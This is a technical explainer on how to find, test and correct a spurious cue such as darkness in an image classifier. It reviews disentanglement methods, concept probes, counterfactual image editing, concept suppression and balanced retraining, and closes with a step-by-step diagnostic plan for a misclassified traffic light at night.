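Suppose a fixed list of properties, such as the light level and an object's colour and position, determines everything in a picture. A method identifies these properties if it is guaranteed to find one direction in the embedding for each property, such that the value along that direction depends only on that property. The order and scale of the directions don't matter, because the pictures don't determine them.

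Leemann and colleagues write this as follows. Let *z* be the list of property values for a picture and *e* its embedding. They assume that *e* = *Dz*, where *D* is an invertible matrix, so the embedding mixes the properties but loses none of them. The method returns a matrix *M* with one direction in each row. It succeeds if, for every picture,

*Me* = *PSz*

where *P* only changes the order of the values and *S* only changes their scale.

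For example, suppose that *z*₁ is darkness, *z*₂ is the brightness of a lamp, and the embedding has two units, *z*₁ + *z*₂ and *z*₁ − *z*₂. Half the sum of the units gives darkness, and half their difference gives the lamp's brightness. The first unit is highest for dark pictures with bright lamps, so if a method returned it unchanged, someone looking at those pictures could easily call it "darkness".

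Earlier work cited by Leemann and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, no method can separate the properties using only unlabelled data. Methods differ in the assumptions they make.

### Four methods and their conditions

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for perpendicular directions along which the values are uncorrelated. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose values are statistically independent, so knowing one value gives no information about the others. Neither method is guaranteed to separate a confound from what it usually accompanies. If most jack-o'-lantern images are dark, for example, darkness and jack-o'-lanterns are correlated, and therefore not independent.

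Leemann and colleagues therefore propose two methods that depend on how each property changes the pixels, not on how often the properties occur together. Both use a table *J*, with a row for each pixel and a column for each property, whose entries give how fast the pixel changes as the property increases. Under disjoint mechanisms, no pixel responds to more than one property, so |*J*|ᵀ|*J*| is zero except on its diagonal. A bird's wing and head, for instance, occupy different pixels. Under independent mechanisms, the effects may overlap but must be orthogonal, meaning that the products of any two properties' effects at each pixel add up to zero, so *J*ᵀ*J* is zero except on its diagonal.

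| Method | Conditions on the properties | Conditions on the embedding or the pixels |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Uncorrelated, with different variances | The embedding encodes them along perpendicular directions |
| ICA | Independent, and at most one follows a bell curve | None beyond *e* = *Dz* |
| Disjoint mechanisms | None | Each property affects its own pixels |
| Independent mechanisms | None | Effects are orthogonal, and their strengths change by different ratios between two pictures |

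The extra condition for independent mechanisms rules out cases where two properties always affect the picture equally strongly. Leemann and colleagues give the example of a sky whose left and right halves are separate properties. If the two halves always had equally strong effects, a split into upper and lower halves would satisfy the orthogonality condition just as well.

Nobody has the table *J* for real photographs, so the methods use the network's own gradients, which show how each unit of the embedding responds to each pixel. For disjoint mechanisms, an algorithm adjusts *M* to minimise the average of ‖*AA*ᵀ − *I*‖². *A* contains the absolute gradients of the new directions, with each row scaled to length 1, and *I* is the identity matrix. The loss is zero when no two directions respond to the same pixels. For independent mechanisms, the algorithm keeps the signs of the gradients. Both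 guarantees also require the network's embedding to be unaffected by any change in a picture that does not come from the listed properties.

### Results on artificial pictures

Leemann and colleagues first tested the theory on two image datasets, each meeting the conditions for one method and violating those for the other. In one, three bars changed from black to white and a fourth moved up and down. These four properties had equally strong effects, so only the disjoint method recovered them. In the other, a single bar changed in colour, width and vertical position. These properties affect the same pixels, so only the independent method recovered them.

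They then used Shapes3D, a collection of computer-generated pictures of an object in a room with six varying properties. They resampled the data so that two properties were correlated, then trained networks to compress and rebuild the pictures. They scored the directions on pictures without the correlation, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means each direction predicts exactly one property. When floor and background colour were correlated, the original units of one network scored 0.497. ICA raised the score to 0.574, independent mechanisms to 0.617 and disjoint mechanisms to 0.641. PCA lowered it to 0.263. Across four kinds of network and three correlated pairs, the disjoint method scored highest in 11 of 12 cases.

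The advantage only partly carried over to real photographs. In 5 of 12 cases using pictures of a moving robot arm, neither new method improved on the network's original units. Leemann and colleagues point out that these networks had not learned the arm's small details well.

The most relevant network here was trained to classify Shapes3D pictures instead of reconstructing them. The table gives its scores for different degrees of correlation between two of the colours, with a smaller *s* meaning a stronger correlation.

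| Correlation | Original units | PCA | ICA | Independent mechanisms | Disjoint mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.343 | 0.652 | 0.266 | 0.369 |
| *s* = 0.2 | 0.247 | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.333 | 0.392 |
| *s* = 0.15 | 0.244 | 0.376 | 0.309 | 0.302 | 0.411 |
| *s* = 0.1 | 0.238 | 0.238 | 0.409 | 0.295 | 0.435 |

ICA is clearly the best method without correlation but loses more than half its score once the colours are moderately correlated. The disjoint method then does best by a narrow margin, but it stays far below the 0.652 that ICA reached on uncorrelated data. All four methods therefore separate a classifier's properties poorly under correlation. Leemann and colleagues explain that scores are higher at *s* = 0.1 because two nearly identical properties behave like a single one, which makes the remaining problem easier. For darkness and night, that would mean finding one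 direction for both rather than separating them.

### Does darkness meet the conditions?

Leemann and colleagues open their paper with the error on the traffic light at night, which they explain using the network's individual units rather than any of the four methods. They do not check whether darkness meets their conditions, but a simple model of a photograph is enough to do so.

Suppose pixel *p* has the value *b* · *r_p*, where *b* is the light level and *r_p* is the reflectance of the surface at that pixel. Raising *b* brightens every pixel except those that show a perfectly black surface. Any other visible property changes some of the same pixels, so pairing it with darkness violates the condition of disjoint mechanisms. The guarantee therefore does not cover the paper's own example. Defining the property more narrowly, as a dark background, would help only a little. A lamp in the foreground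 might then have its own pixels, but buildings and trees in the background would still share theirs with darkness.

Independent mechanisms fare somewhat better. Suppose that another property *t* changes the surfaces. The light level affects pixel *p* at the rate *r_p*, and *t* affects it at the rate *b* · d*r_p*/d*t*. The products of the two effects add up to:

*b* · Σ *r_p* · d*r_p*/d*t* = (*b*/2) · d(Σ *r_p*²)/d*t*

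This is zero if *t* leaves the sum of the squared surface values unchanged. A traffic light that moves sideways in front of a plain wall leaves the sum unchanged because it darkens some pixels and uncovers equally many light ones. Fresh snow changes the sum because it makes the whole scene lighter, as more light would.

Lamps and candles also violate the condition, because they and the ambient light can only brighten pixels, but the violation can be small. If a picture has 196 equally bright squares and a lamp brightens only one of them, the cosine similarity between the lamp's effect and the ambient light's is 1/14, or 0.07 (orthogonal effects would have a similarity of 0). For a street lamp that evenly lights half the squares, the similarity is 0.71. The overlap under disjoint mechanisms is equally large for these light sources, because there are no negative effects to cancel the positive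 ones.

The extra condition is less of a problem. If the light level falls by half, the effects of all surface properties also fall by half, while the effect of the light level stays the same. These effects therefore change by different ratios, which the theory requires for separating darkness from surface properties. Lamps don't meet the condition because their effect on the pixels doesn't depend on the ambient light, so it also stays the same. Separating them from darkness would require comparing different scenes.

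All four guarantees also assume that the embedding preserves every property. Degradation breaks this assumption, so the theory applies only to darkness that misleads the network.

A method can still work without a guarantee. The disjoint method helped on Shapes3D, which meets the conditions only roughly. In photographs of birds, the first direction it found ran from black birds to white ones, which is a kind of lightness, but of the bird rather than the scene. None of these experiments deliberately varied the lighting, so it is unknown how well either method would isolate darkness.

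### Accurate detectors of the wrong property

Labelling pictures "dark" or "bright" lets a person choose which property a linear probe is trained to detect. Researchers usually check the probe by measuring its accuracy on new pictures, but Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) found in *Probing the Probes* that this check is unreliable.

They trained probes for 148 kinds of object on the embeddings of a ResNet-50, using 50 pictures that contained the object and 50 that did not. For example, they then ran the horse probe on more pictures without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly labelled "horse". They trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary pictures without horses. None of the second probe's training pictures contained a horse, so it could only learn what tends to surround one.

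On average, the second probes detected the real objects with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the normal probes. The vectors of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". This suggests that much of what a normal probe learns is the object's usual surroundings.

When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with random ones, the accuracy of normal probes fell from 83% to 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Some of this drop may have occurred because objects pasted onto other pictures look unnatural. Even probes trained on object outlines, which should depend least on the background, were only about 60% accurate on the altered pictures.

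Training on outlines wouldn't work for darkness, which has no outline, but another of their remedies would, namely giving each feature the same weight everywhere in the picture. Probes without this restriction often detected buildings from the upper corners of the picture, presumably by relying on the sky there. A probe for darkness could easily come to rely on a black sky in the same place, and would then miss a dark room.

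A probe that responds to two properties also distorts the explanations based on it. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls such concepts entangled, and notes that a TCAV score for one includes, without the user realizing it, the network's sensitivity to the other. If the vector for darkness partly represents streets, a high darkness score for the class "traffic light" might only mean that the network associates traffic lights with streets.

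One proposed remedy is to add a penalty during training that pushes the vectors towards right angles. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) used this on celebrity portraits, where it had found very similar vectors for "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open", which often occur together. But two perpendicular vectors can both be wrong. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also doubt that the penalty constrains the vectors much unless many are trained together, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions.

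### The choice of example pictures

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested how much a concept vector depends on the pictures used to define it. Using one network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, they learned two vectors for each of 32 concepts, one from each of two public image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. The vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUC of 92% on one collection and 88% on the other. Yet the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was below 0.1, so they were almost unrelated.

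Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect this is because the collections differ in content. For instance, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20k pictures. Another likely reason is that many different directions can separate a small set of examples. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that a linear classifier could perfectly separate the training pictures for all 148 of their concepts, which leaves many possible directions for each concept.

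The names automatically given to units can also change with the image collection. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 units of the network using ADE20k and then Pascal, and 60 of them received very different names. One unit was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The name "candles" for the unit in the traffic-light case may also depend on the pictures used to describe that unit.

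It is better to take a probe's example pictures from the same kind of source as the network's training data, but to choose them so that darkness is not associated with a particular scene. Using examples with a similar distribution to the training data has been recommended, but this can preserve the association. If most dark training pictures show streets, most dark examples will too, and the probe can learn "street" instead of "dark".

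### How much correlation is too much?

In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher trained networks to name the concepts in generated pictures of six geometric shapes, controlling how often a torus (a ring) appeared together with an icosphere (a faceted ball). On test pictures without this correlation, the network always recognised the torus, but its accuracy on the icosphere dropped once the correlation in training reached about 0.9. An ordinary test set did not reveal this drop, which occurred at lower correlations when there was less training data.

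When two shapes always appeared together in training, the network usually learned the more distinctive one and used it to predict the other. After training on pictures that paired the torus and icosphere this way, it was 99.5% accurate on the torus and 43.1% on the icosphere. Darkness is probably easy to learn, so in a similar network the darkness detector might work correctly, while the detector for "candle" or "street at night" might detect darkness instead.

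Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, found problems at lower correlations, though in language models. They generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and varied how often two labels, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They then measured how closely the best unit or probe for each concept matched the true labels. Linear probes and SpADE, a type of sparse autoencoder, deteriorated once the correlation exceeded about 0.5.

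The two thresholds come from different kinds of data and different measures, so neither gives a safe limit for photographs. If half the pictures are dark and half are bright, a correlation of 0.5 could mean that streets appear in 75% of the dark pictures and 25% of the bright ones. At 0.9, those shares would be 95% and 5%. The worked example's correlation of 0.8 is between these two.

Another type of autoencoder remained stable even at a correlation of 1. It learns from differences between the embeddings of paired inputs in which some concepts have changed. Mueller and colleagues also note that, in theory, a couple of examples in which two concepts don't vary together are enough to separate them. The experiments with shapes suggest that in practice a network needs many more.

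Even if concepts are well separated on such measures, changing one may still affect the others. When Mueller and colleagues strongly activated the best unit for one concept, the language model's representation of several unrelated concepts also changed. Removing "darkness" from an image classifier's embedding might therefore alter its information about lamps or streets, even if the darkness unit seemed to respond only to darkness.

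### Collecting examples of darkness

These results suggest that the pictures chosen for a darkness detector should include, for each thing that usually accompanies darkness, dark pictures without it and bright pictures with it.

| Usual companion | Dark pictures without it | Bright pictures with it |
|---|---|---|
| Night | Underexposed daytime photographs, tunnels, rooms with the curtains drawn | Floodlit stadiums, long exposures at night |
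| Streets | Dark forests, beaches and rooms | Streets at noon |
| Candles and lamps | Dark scenes with no visible light source | Candles and lamps in daylight |
| Camera noise | Underexposed photographs at low sensitivity | Well-exposed photographs at high sensitivity |

The proportions of the examples matter as much as their variety. Streets should be equally common among the dark and the bright examples, or the detector can use them as evidence of whether an image is dark. The classes the network might be confusing, here traffic lights and jack-o'-lanterns, should be balanced in the same way.

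The simplest way to balance scene content between dark and bright images is to use pairs. A fixed camera can photograph the same street and lamps twice, once with a normal exposure and once with a short one, so that everything that stays the same cancels out in the difference between the two embeddings. Digitally darkened copies are easier to make but lack the noise and colour changes of real low light. A collection with both real and digitally darkened images would show whether the detector depends on that noise and those colour changes.

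If a dataset can't be balanced, its rare pictures can be given more weight in training. Heidemann and colleagues did this with pictures that showed only one of two correlated shapes. At a correlation of 0.94, the extra weight raised accuracy on the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6% and on the cube, in a separate dataset, from 75.6% to 83.2%. The networks still did worse than those trained on uncorrelated data.

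Testing the detector requires separate scores for pictures that follow the usual pattern and pictures that break it. For streets, the first group contains dark streets and bright scenes without streets, and the second contains bright streets and dark scenes without streets. A detector that responds to darkness itself should do about equally well on both. Heidemann and colleagues recommend this comparison but also found a case where it was misleading. For two digits on German traffic signs, it suggested that the network had failed to learn the "2". But erasing each digit from a picture suggested that the "2" influenced both predictions and the "1" influenced neither.

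Examining the false positives also helps. If the detector labels many bright pictures of candles as dark, those pictures belong among the bright examples in the next round of training. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest collecting such difficult negatives. They also suggest training on altered copies of pictures in which the concept stays the same, such as mirrored copies, which are as dark as the originals.

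A balanced collection of examples may still produce a poor detector, because the network itself may not separate darkness from the things that usually come with it. In one experiment by Leemann and colleagues, the new methods lost their advantage when the correlation between two colours reached about 0.85, possibly because the network had merged the colours in its embedding. If a network has merged darkness and night, no choice of examples will yield a separate direction for darkness.

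## How can one confirm that the suspected condition causes the errors?

A concept that turns up in a search is only a hypothesis about what causes the errors. In the traffic-light case, the "candles" unit may not represent darkness, and it may not have caused the error. Testing the hypothesis requires changing the darkness in the scene, in the picture, inside the network or in the training data, and seeing whether the errors change with it. Each of these changes also affects something besides darkness, so one positive result is rarely enough to confirm the cause.

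### Relighting the same object

The most direct test is to put a camera on a tripod and photograph the same traffic light at noon and after dark. The street and the distance stay the same, so a different prediction must come from the lighting or from its effects on the camera, such as noise and glare.

Darkening an existing picture with software is easier but less reliable. Multiplying every pixel value by 0.1 leaves only about 26 of the usual 256 brightness levels, so it removes detail as well as light. If the classifier's software standardises each picture separately, it also mostly cancels the darkening before the picture reaches the network.

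Real darkness also hides detail, so it helps to check which wrong classes the network predicts at night. If the traffic light is hard to make out, the errors should scatter over many classes, such as poles, street signs and parking meters. If the network associates darkness with certain classes, the errors should concentrate in jack-o'-lanterns and perhaps a few other classes that people photograph in the dark, such as candles.

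This comparison can mislead too, because some networks give the same answer whenever a picture shows little detail. As a control, one can blur the daytime pictures until they cause as many errors as the night ones. If the network also labels the blurred traffic lights as jack-o'-lanterns, darkness is not the reason for that error.

Photographing jack-o'-lanterns in daylight is an even better check. If darkness only hides things, the network should become more confident because the pumpkin is easier to see, whereas it should become less confident if darkness is a confound.

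In the two-class example, photographing each kind of object once in bright light and once in the dark separates the two effects. The table shows how much the log-odds of "jack-o'-lantern" change from the bright picture to the dark one, assuming the classifier recognizes the shape correctly in both.

| Effect of darkness | Traffic light | Jack-o'-lantern |
|---|---|---|
| Misleads the classifier | +4.39 | +4.39 |
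| Makes the shape cue less reliable (85% by day, 60% at night) | +1.33 | −1.33 |
| Both | +5.72 | +3.07 |

The average of the two changes is the effect of the confound (4.39), and half their difference is the effect of degradation (1.33). Real networks do not add up evidence this simply, and darkness may hide one class more than the other. If darkness completely hid the shape of traffic lights and left jack-o'-lanterns untouched, the average change would be 0.87 even without a confound. But in this model, lost information can only leave the classifier undecided, so a confident "jack-o'-lantern" needs some evidence in favour of that class.

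### Generating the other version of a picture

Researchers can't retake most of the pictures in a dataset, but they can generate counterfactual images, versions of the pictures with one property changed and the rest kept the same as far as possible. Recent methods use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps to produce a picture.

In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) used the public model Stable Diffusion to study units of a ResNet-50 that other researchers had labelled as spurious. They started from a real photograph and found the noise and text inputs that made Stable Diffusion reproduce it. They then adjusted these inputs step by step to raise or lower the unit's activation, while penalizing changes to the object. Raising the activation of a unit linked to fiddler crabs added sand to the image, and lowering it removed sand. Changing the activation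 of a unit linked to prairie chickens had the same effect on dry grass. The animals barely changed, but the network's confidence in the correct class changed greatly.

Researchers also produced errors on purpose. Starting from pictures of a fireboat and an alligator, they increased the activation of a combination of units associated with great white sharks. The surface of the water changed and the network classified the images as "great white shark", although the boat and the alligator were still visible and nothing like a shark had appeared. These are selected examples, but they show more than a correlation. The approach would need some adapting for darkness, because darkness also changes the object, which the penalty would discourage.

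Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, tested a faster method, DiDAE, on a confound that is close to darkness. It edits a picture as follows:

1. A network whose numbers stay fixed turns the picture into an embedding *z*.
2. A list of directions, one for each concept, gives the amount *c_k* of concept *k* in the embedding. The directions can come from labelled pictures, from a sparse autoencoder or from a standard matrix decomposition.
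3. The software replaces *c_k* with *c′_k*, the smallest or largest amount found in a set of validation pictures: *z*′ = *z* + (*c′_k* − *c_k*)*v_k*, where *v_k* is the concept's direction.
4. A diffusion model trained to turn embeddings into pictures draws the result. It also receives a code computed from the original picture, which holds what the embedding leaves out, such as pose and texture.

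Square is a set of artificial pictures, each showing a small square on a plain background. The class depends on how bright the square is. The confound is the brightness of the background, which agrees with the class in 98% of the training pictures but has no association with it in the test pictures.

DiDAE made two edits to each picture, one changing the square and the other the background. For 82% of the pictures, its best edit changed the predictions of both the classifier and a second network trained to imitate it. The strongest competing method, SCE, achieved this for 92%, but it produced only about one picture every 50 seconds, while DiDAE produced about 48 per second. The conditions were favourable, because the network that computed the embeddings had learned the position and both brightness values from correct labels.

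On Square, software can read both brightness values directly from the picture, so it is easy to check that nothing else changed. This is not possible with photographs, so Bender and colleagues compute the embedding of the generated picture and count the edit only if the intended concept moved in the right direction and the classifier changed its answer. They tried this on a classifier for fireboats and lifeboats, after planting a link between fireboats and water jets in its training data. Calculations on the embeddings alone suggested that changing the water-jet concept would change 444 answers, and 92 of these changes passed the check. For a concept that a program had named "hertfordshire", only 4 of 309 suggested changes passed.

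The check applies only to the intended concept, so an edit passes even if it also removes half the street. When the researchers edited a railway-track concept in pictures of freight and passenger cars, the method often rebuilt the whole scene, and some of the edited pictures had no car left. A diffusion model trained on ordinary photographs might likewise add a flame when it darkens a scene. For darkness, it would make sense to measure the other concepts too and have people compare the pairs without knowing the classifier's output.

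The suspected condition may still be causing the errors even if an edit leaves the predicted class unchanged. If a classifier uses both the square and the background, changing one leaves the other still supporting the original class, and Bender and colleagues compare the outcome to a coin toss. The change in the class scores is therefore more informative than the predicted class.

A changed answer also does not show that the condition causes many errors. Editing the tracks changed the freight-car classifier's answers, yet it misclassified only 2 of the 45 real test pictures with tracks.

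### Suppressing the concept

The third test leaves the picture alone and changes the embedding. Let *a* be the embedding, *v* a direction of length 1 that represents darkness, and *r* the average embedding of bright pictures. Then

*a*′ = *a* − (*v* · *a*)*v* + (*v* · *r*)*v*

has the darkness of an average bright picture and is otherwise the same as *a*. The rest of the network then computes its answer from *a*′.

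In the worked example, this would make the classifier label the misclassified traffic light at night "traffic light" with a probability of 98%. It should also make the classifier misclassify jack-o'-lanterns at night, since it would treat them as bright. If both happen, the classifier was using whatever *v* represents.

The direction *v* may partly represent streets or lamps as well as darkness. Learning *v* from pictures of a single class, such as traffic lights by day and at night, at least prevents it from representing the difference between classes. Suppressing random directions and suppressing a direction for flames are both useful controls. Suppression can also damage evidence that the network should use, as may have happened in Vitry and colleagues' experiment with coloured digits.

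If the errors persist after removing the direction that represents darkness, darkness may still be the cause. Bender and colleagues explain that a network can store the same concept in several directions, so some of it remains when one is removed. They compared two ways of correcting a linear classifier trained on embeddings of the Square pictures. Removing the background direction and retraining closed 53% of the gap between the classifier's balanced accuracy and 100%, while retraining on counterfactual images closed 85%. For a classifier of hair colour that relied on gender, the figures were 23% and 71%.

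The layer at which the concept is suppressed also matters. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* includes a method called P-ClArC, which suppresses a concept with the formula above and then retrains the later layers. For a background-brightness confound like the one in Square, it worked best directly after the first convolutional layer. For gender in portraits, it worked best at the fourth layer in one dataset and the sixth in another. A test at the last layer alone could therefore miss a simple property such as darkness. Leaving out the retraining is also better for a diagnosis, because retraining might correct the errors for other reasons.

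### Retraining with balanced lighting

If the network learned to use darkness because of an association in its training data, training it again on data balanced to break that association should remove the errors. Networks vary between training runs, so the comparison needs several runs on both the original and the balanced data.

Balancing the data also gives the network more traffic lights at night to learn from. It may improve because it has learned what they look like, which would be a cure for degradation. A third training set can separate the two explanations:

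| Training set | Dark jack-o'-lanterns | Bright jack-o'-lanterns | Dark traffic lights | Bright traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 | 100 | 100 | 900 |
| Balanced | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Larger, with the original association | 4,500 | 500 | 500 | 4,500 |

The second and third sets contain the same number of pictures of traffic lights at night. If the errors disappear only with the balanced set, a shortage of such pictures did not cause them.

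Often there are too few counterexamples for this, and researchers try to correct the existing network instead. The reproducibility study compared five methods of doing so:

- **DFR** retrains only the last layer, on equally many pictures from each group.
- **Group DRO** retrains the whole network and gives more weight to groups with a high loss.
- **P-ClArC** suppresses the concept and retrains the later layers.
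- **RR-ClArC** penalises the network for being sensitive to the concept, much as Yan and colleagues did with dark corners.
- **CFKD** generates counterfactual images. A teacher picks out those in which only the confound has changed, and the network trains on them with their original labels.

Four of the five datasets came in two versions, with 1,000 pictures each for training and validation. In one version, the confound agreed with the class in 98% of the pictures, which left eight training pictures in each of the two rare groups. In the other, only one group was rare. The fifth dataset, Follicles, had 1,507 pictures in which the confound and the class were naturally associated. The table shows the balanced accuracy of methods given the correct group labels, for the 98% versions and for Follicles.

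| Dataset and confound | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling faces, opacity of a watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair, gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Breast cancer tissue, colour cast of the hospital | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
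| Ovarian follicles, size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

The uncorrected Squares network was 97.5% accurate on its validation pictures but 1.8% accurate on its worst group in the balanced test. CFKD raised that group's accuracy to 88.3%. CFKD did best on six of the nine versions, but it made no difference on the second version of the cancer data, where DFR did best.

There are reasons to doubt this ranking. One of the researchers helped to develop CFKD. CFKD also had a teacher that the other methods lacked, a network trained on data without the association, which stood in for a human expert. DFR had to reuse pictures that the network had already been trained on, although its inventors recommend new ones. On most datasets it had only 32 pictures, and the network usually classified them all correctly before the correction began, so DFR had little to learn from. Bender and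 colleagues also report that counterfactual images beat the other methods on Square, but this is probably not independent confirmation, because their figures for DFR, Group DRO and P-ClArC match the table to within rounding.

All the methods except CFKD need group labels. When the researchers obtained these labels by clustering heat maps, they were usable for only five of the nine dataset versions, and usually only after someone had picked out the clusters by hand. Clustering worked almost perfectly for background brightness. It is often unnecessary for lighting, though, because software can measure a picture's brightness, and many cameras record the time and exposure.

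### What a successful correction proves

A successful correction does not prove that the diagnosis was right, because a correction can evidently work with a rather poor description of the confound. In the watermark experiment, only 20% of the pictures that the clustering placed in one rare group belonged there, and only 58% of those it placed in the other. Yet P-ClArC raised balanced accuracy from 51.3% to 64.6% with these labels, almost as high as the 65.9% it reached with the correct ones. Similarly, if balancing dark and bright pictures removes an error, the true cue may be night-time streets, or the noise in pictures taken at high sensitivity, rather than darkness itself.

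Small improvements are weak evidence. On Squares, RR-ClArC reached 86.8% with labels from clustering and 79.6% with the correct labels, though the two sets of labels were almost identical. Most of that difference must come from chance in training and in choosing among the trained networks, since each rare group had only two validation pictures.

An unsuccessful correction is even weaker evidence about whether the suspected condition causes the errors. The researchers built the Squares data themselves, so they knew the confound was background brightness, and the network relied on it almost completely. Yet DFR improved balanced accuracy by only one point.

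A correction is more convincing evidence if it removes the errors that the hypothesis predicts, leaves the others, and works better than the same procedure with a random concept or shuffled group labels. Balanced accuracy can rise even when a correction fails. For blond hair, DFR raised balanced accuracy slightly, while accuracy on the worst group fell from 38.2% to 35.8%.

### From one misclassified traffic light to a verdict

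Here is how the tests could fit together for the traffic light at night. The counts are invented.

1. **Check that the explanation is possible.** Compute the full scores for both classes and check whether "jack-o'-lantern" leads by less than the 0.17 that the "candles" unit added to its lead. Then measure the brightness of the training pictures in both classes. If the jack-o'-lanterns are no darker than the traffic lights, the network probably didn't learn the association from these data.

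2. **Relight other traffic lights.** Photograph 100 of them by day and at night from the same position, and discard the pairs in which people can't recognise the light at night. Suppose that 90 pairs remain, and that the network gets 4 wrong by day and 36 at night, 25 of them as jack-o'-lanterns. Now blur the daytime pictures until it again gets about 36 wrong. If only 2 of those are jack-o'-lanterns, lost detail doesn't explain the pattern. If about 25 are, the confound hypothesis is in trouble.

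3. **Relight the other class.** Photograph jack-o'-lanterns at night and in daylight. The score for "jack-o'-lantern" should fall relative to "traffic light" in daylight, even if the network still gives the right answer.

4. **Separate darkness from the lamp.** Photograph some of the traffic lights at night with the lamps covered, and lit candles in bright rooms. If the network says "jack-o'-lantern" only when something glows in the dark, the confound is a light in dark surroundings, and general darkness is the wrong name for it.

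5. **Edit the original picture.** Nobody can rephotograph it, so generate a daylight version, and use it only if people agree that the traffic light and the street are unchanged. Record how far the two scores move.

6. **Suppress darkness in the network.** Use the night pictures from step 2, try several layers, and retrain nothing. Compare the result with random directions and with directions for flames and streets. Check the jack-o'-lanterns too, whose scores should fall.

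7. **Retrain.** Use the original, the balanced and the larger set, with several runs of each. If this is too expensive for the whole network, retrain the last layer on balanced pictures that the network has not seen before, but don't treat a failure as a refutation.

The relighting tests give the strongest evidence because they use real pictures and the unaltered network. If the errors concentrate on jack-o'-lanterns in the dark, blurring doesn't reproduce this pattern, and the jack-o'-lanterns' scores fall in daylight, the network uses darkness (or the glow, depending on step 4) as evidence. Suppression can support this conclusion, but failed suppression doesn't refute it. To show that the association in the training data caused the errors, training on the balanced set must also remove them, and training on the larger set must not.

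One should reject the confound if the night errors scatter over many classes, or if blurring the images produces the same wrong class as darkness does. The result may also be mixed. Balanced training may remove the 25 jack-o'-lantern answers but leave most of the other 11 errors, which would mean that the traffic lights in the remaining errors were too dark for the network to recognise.
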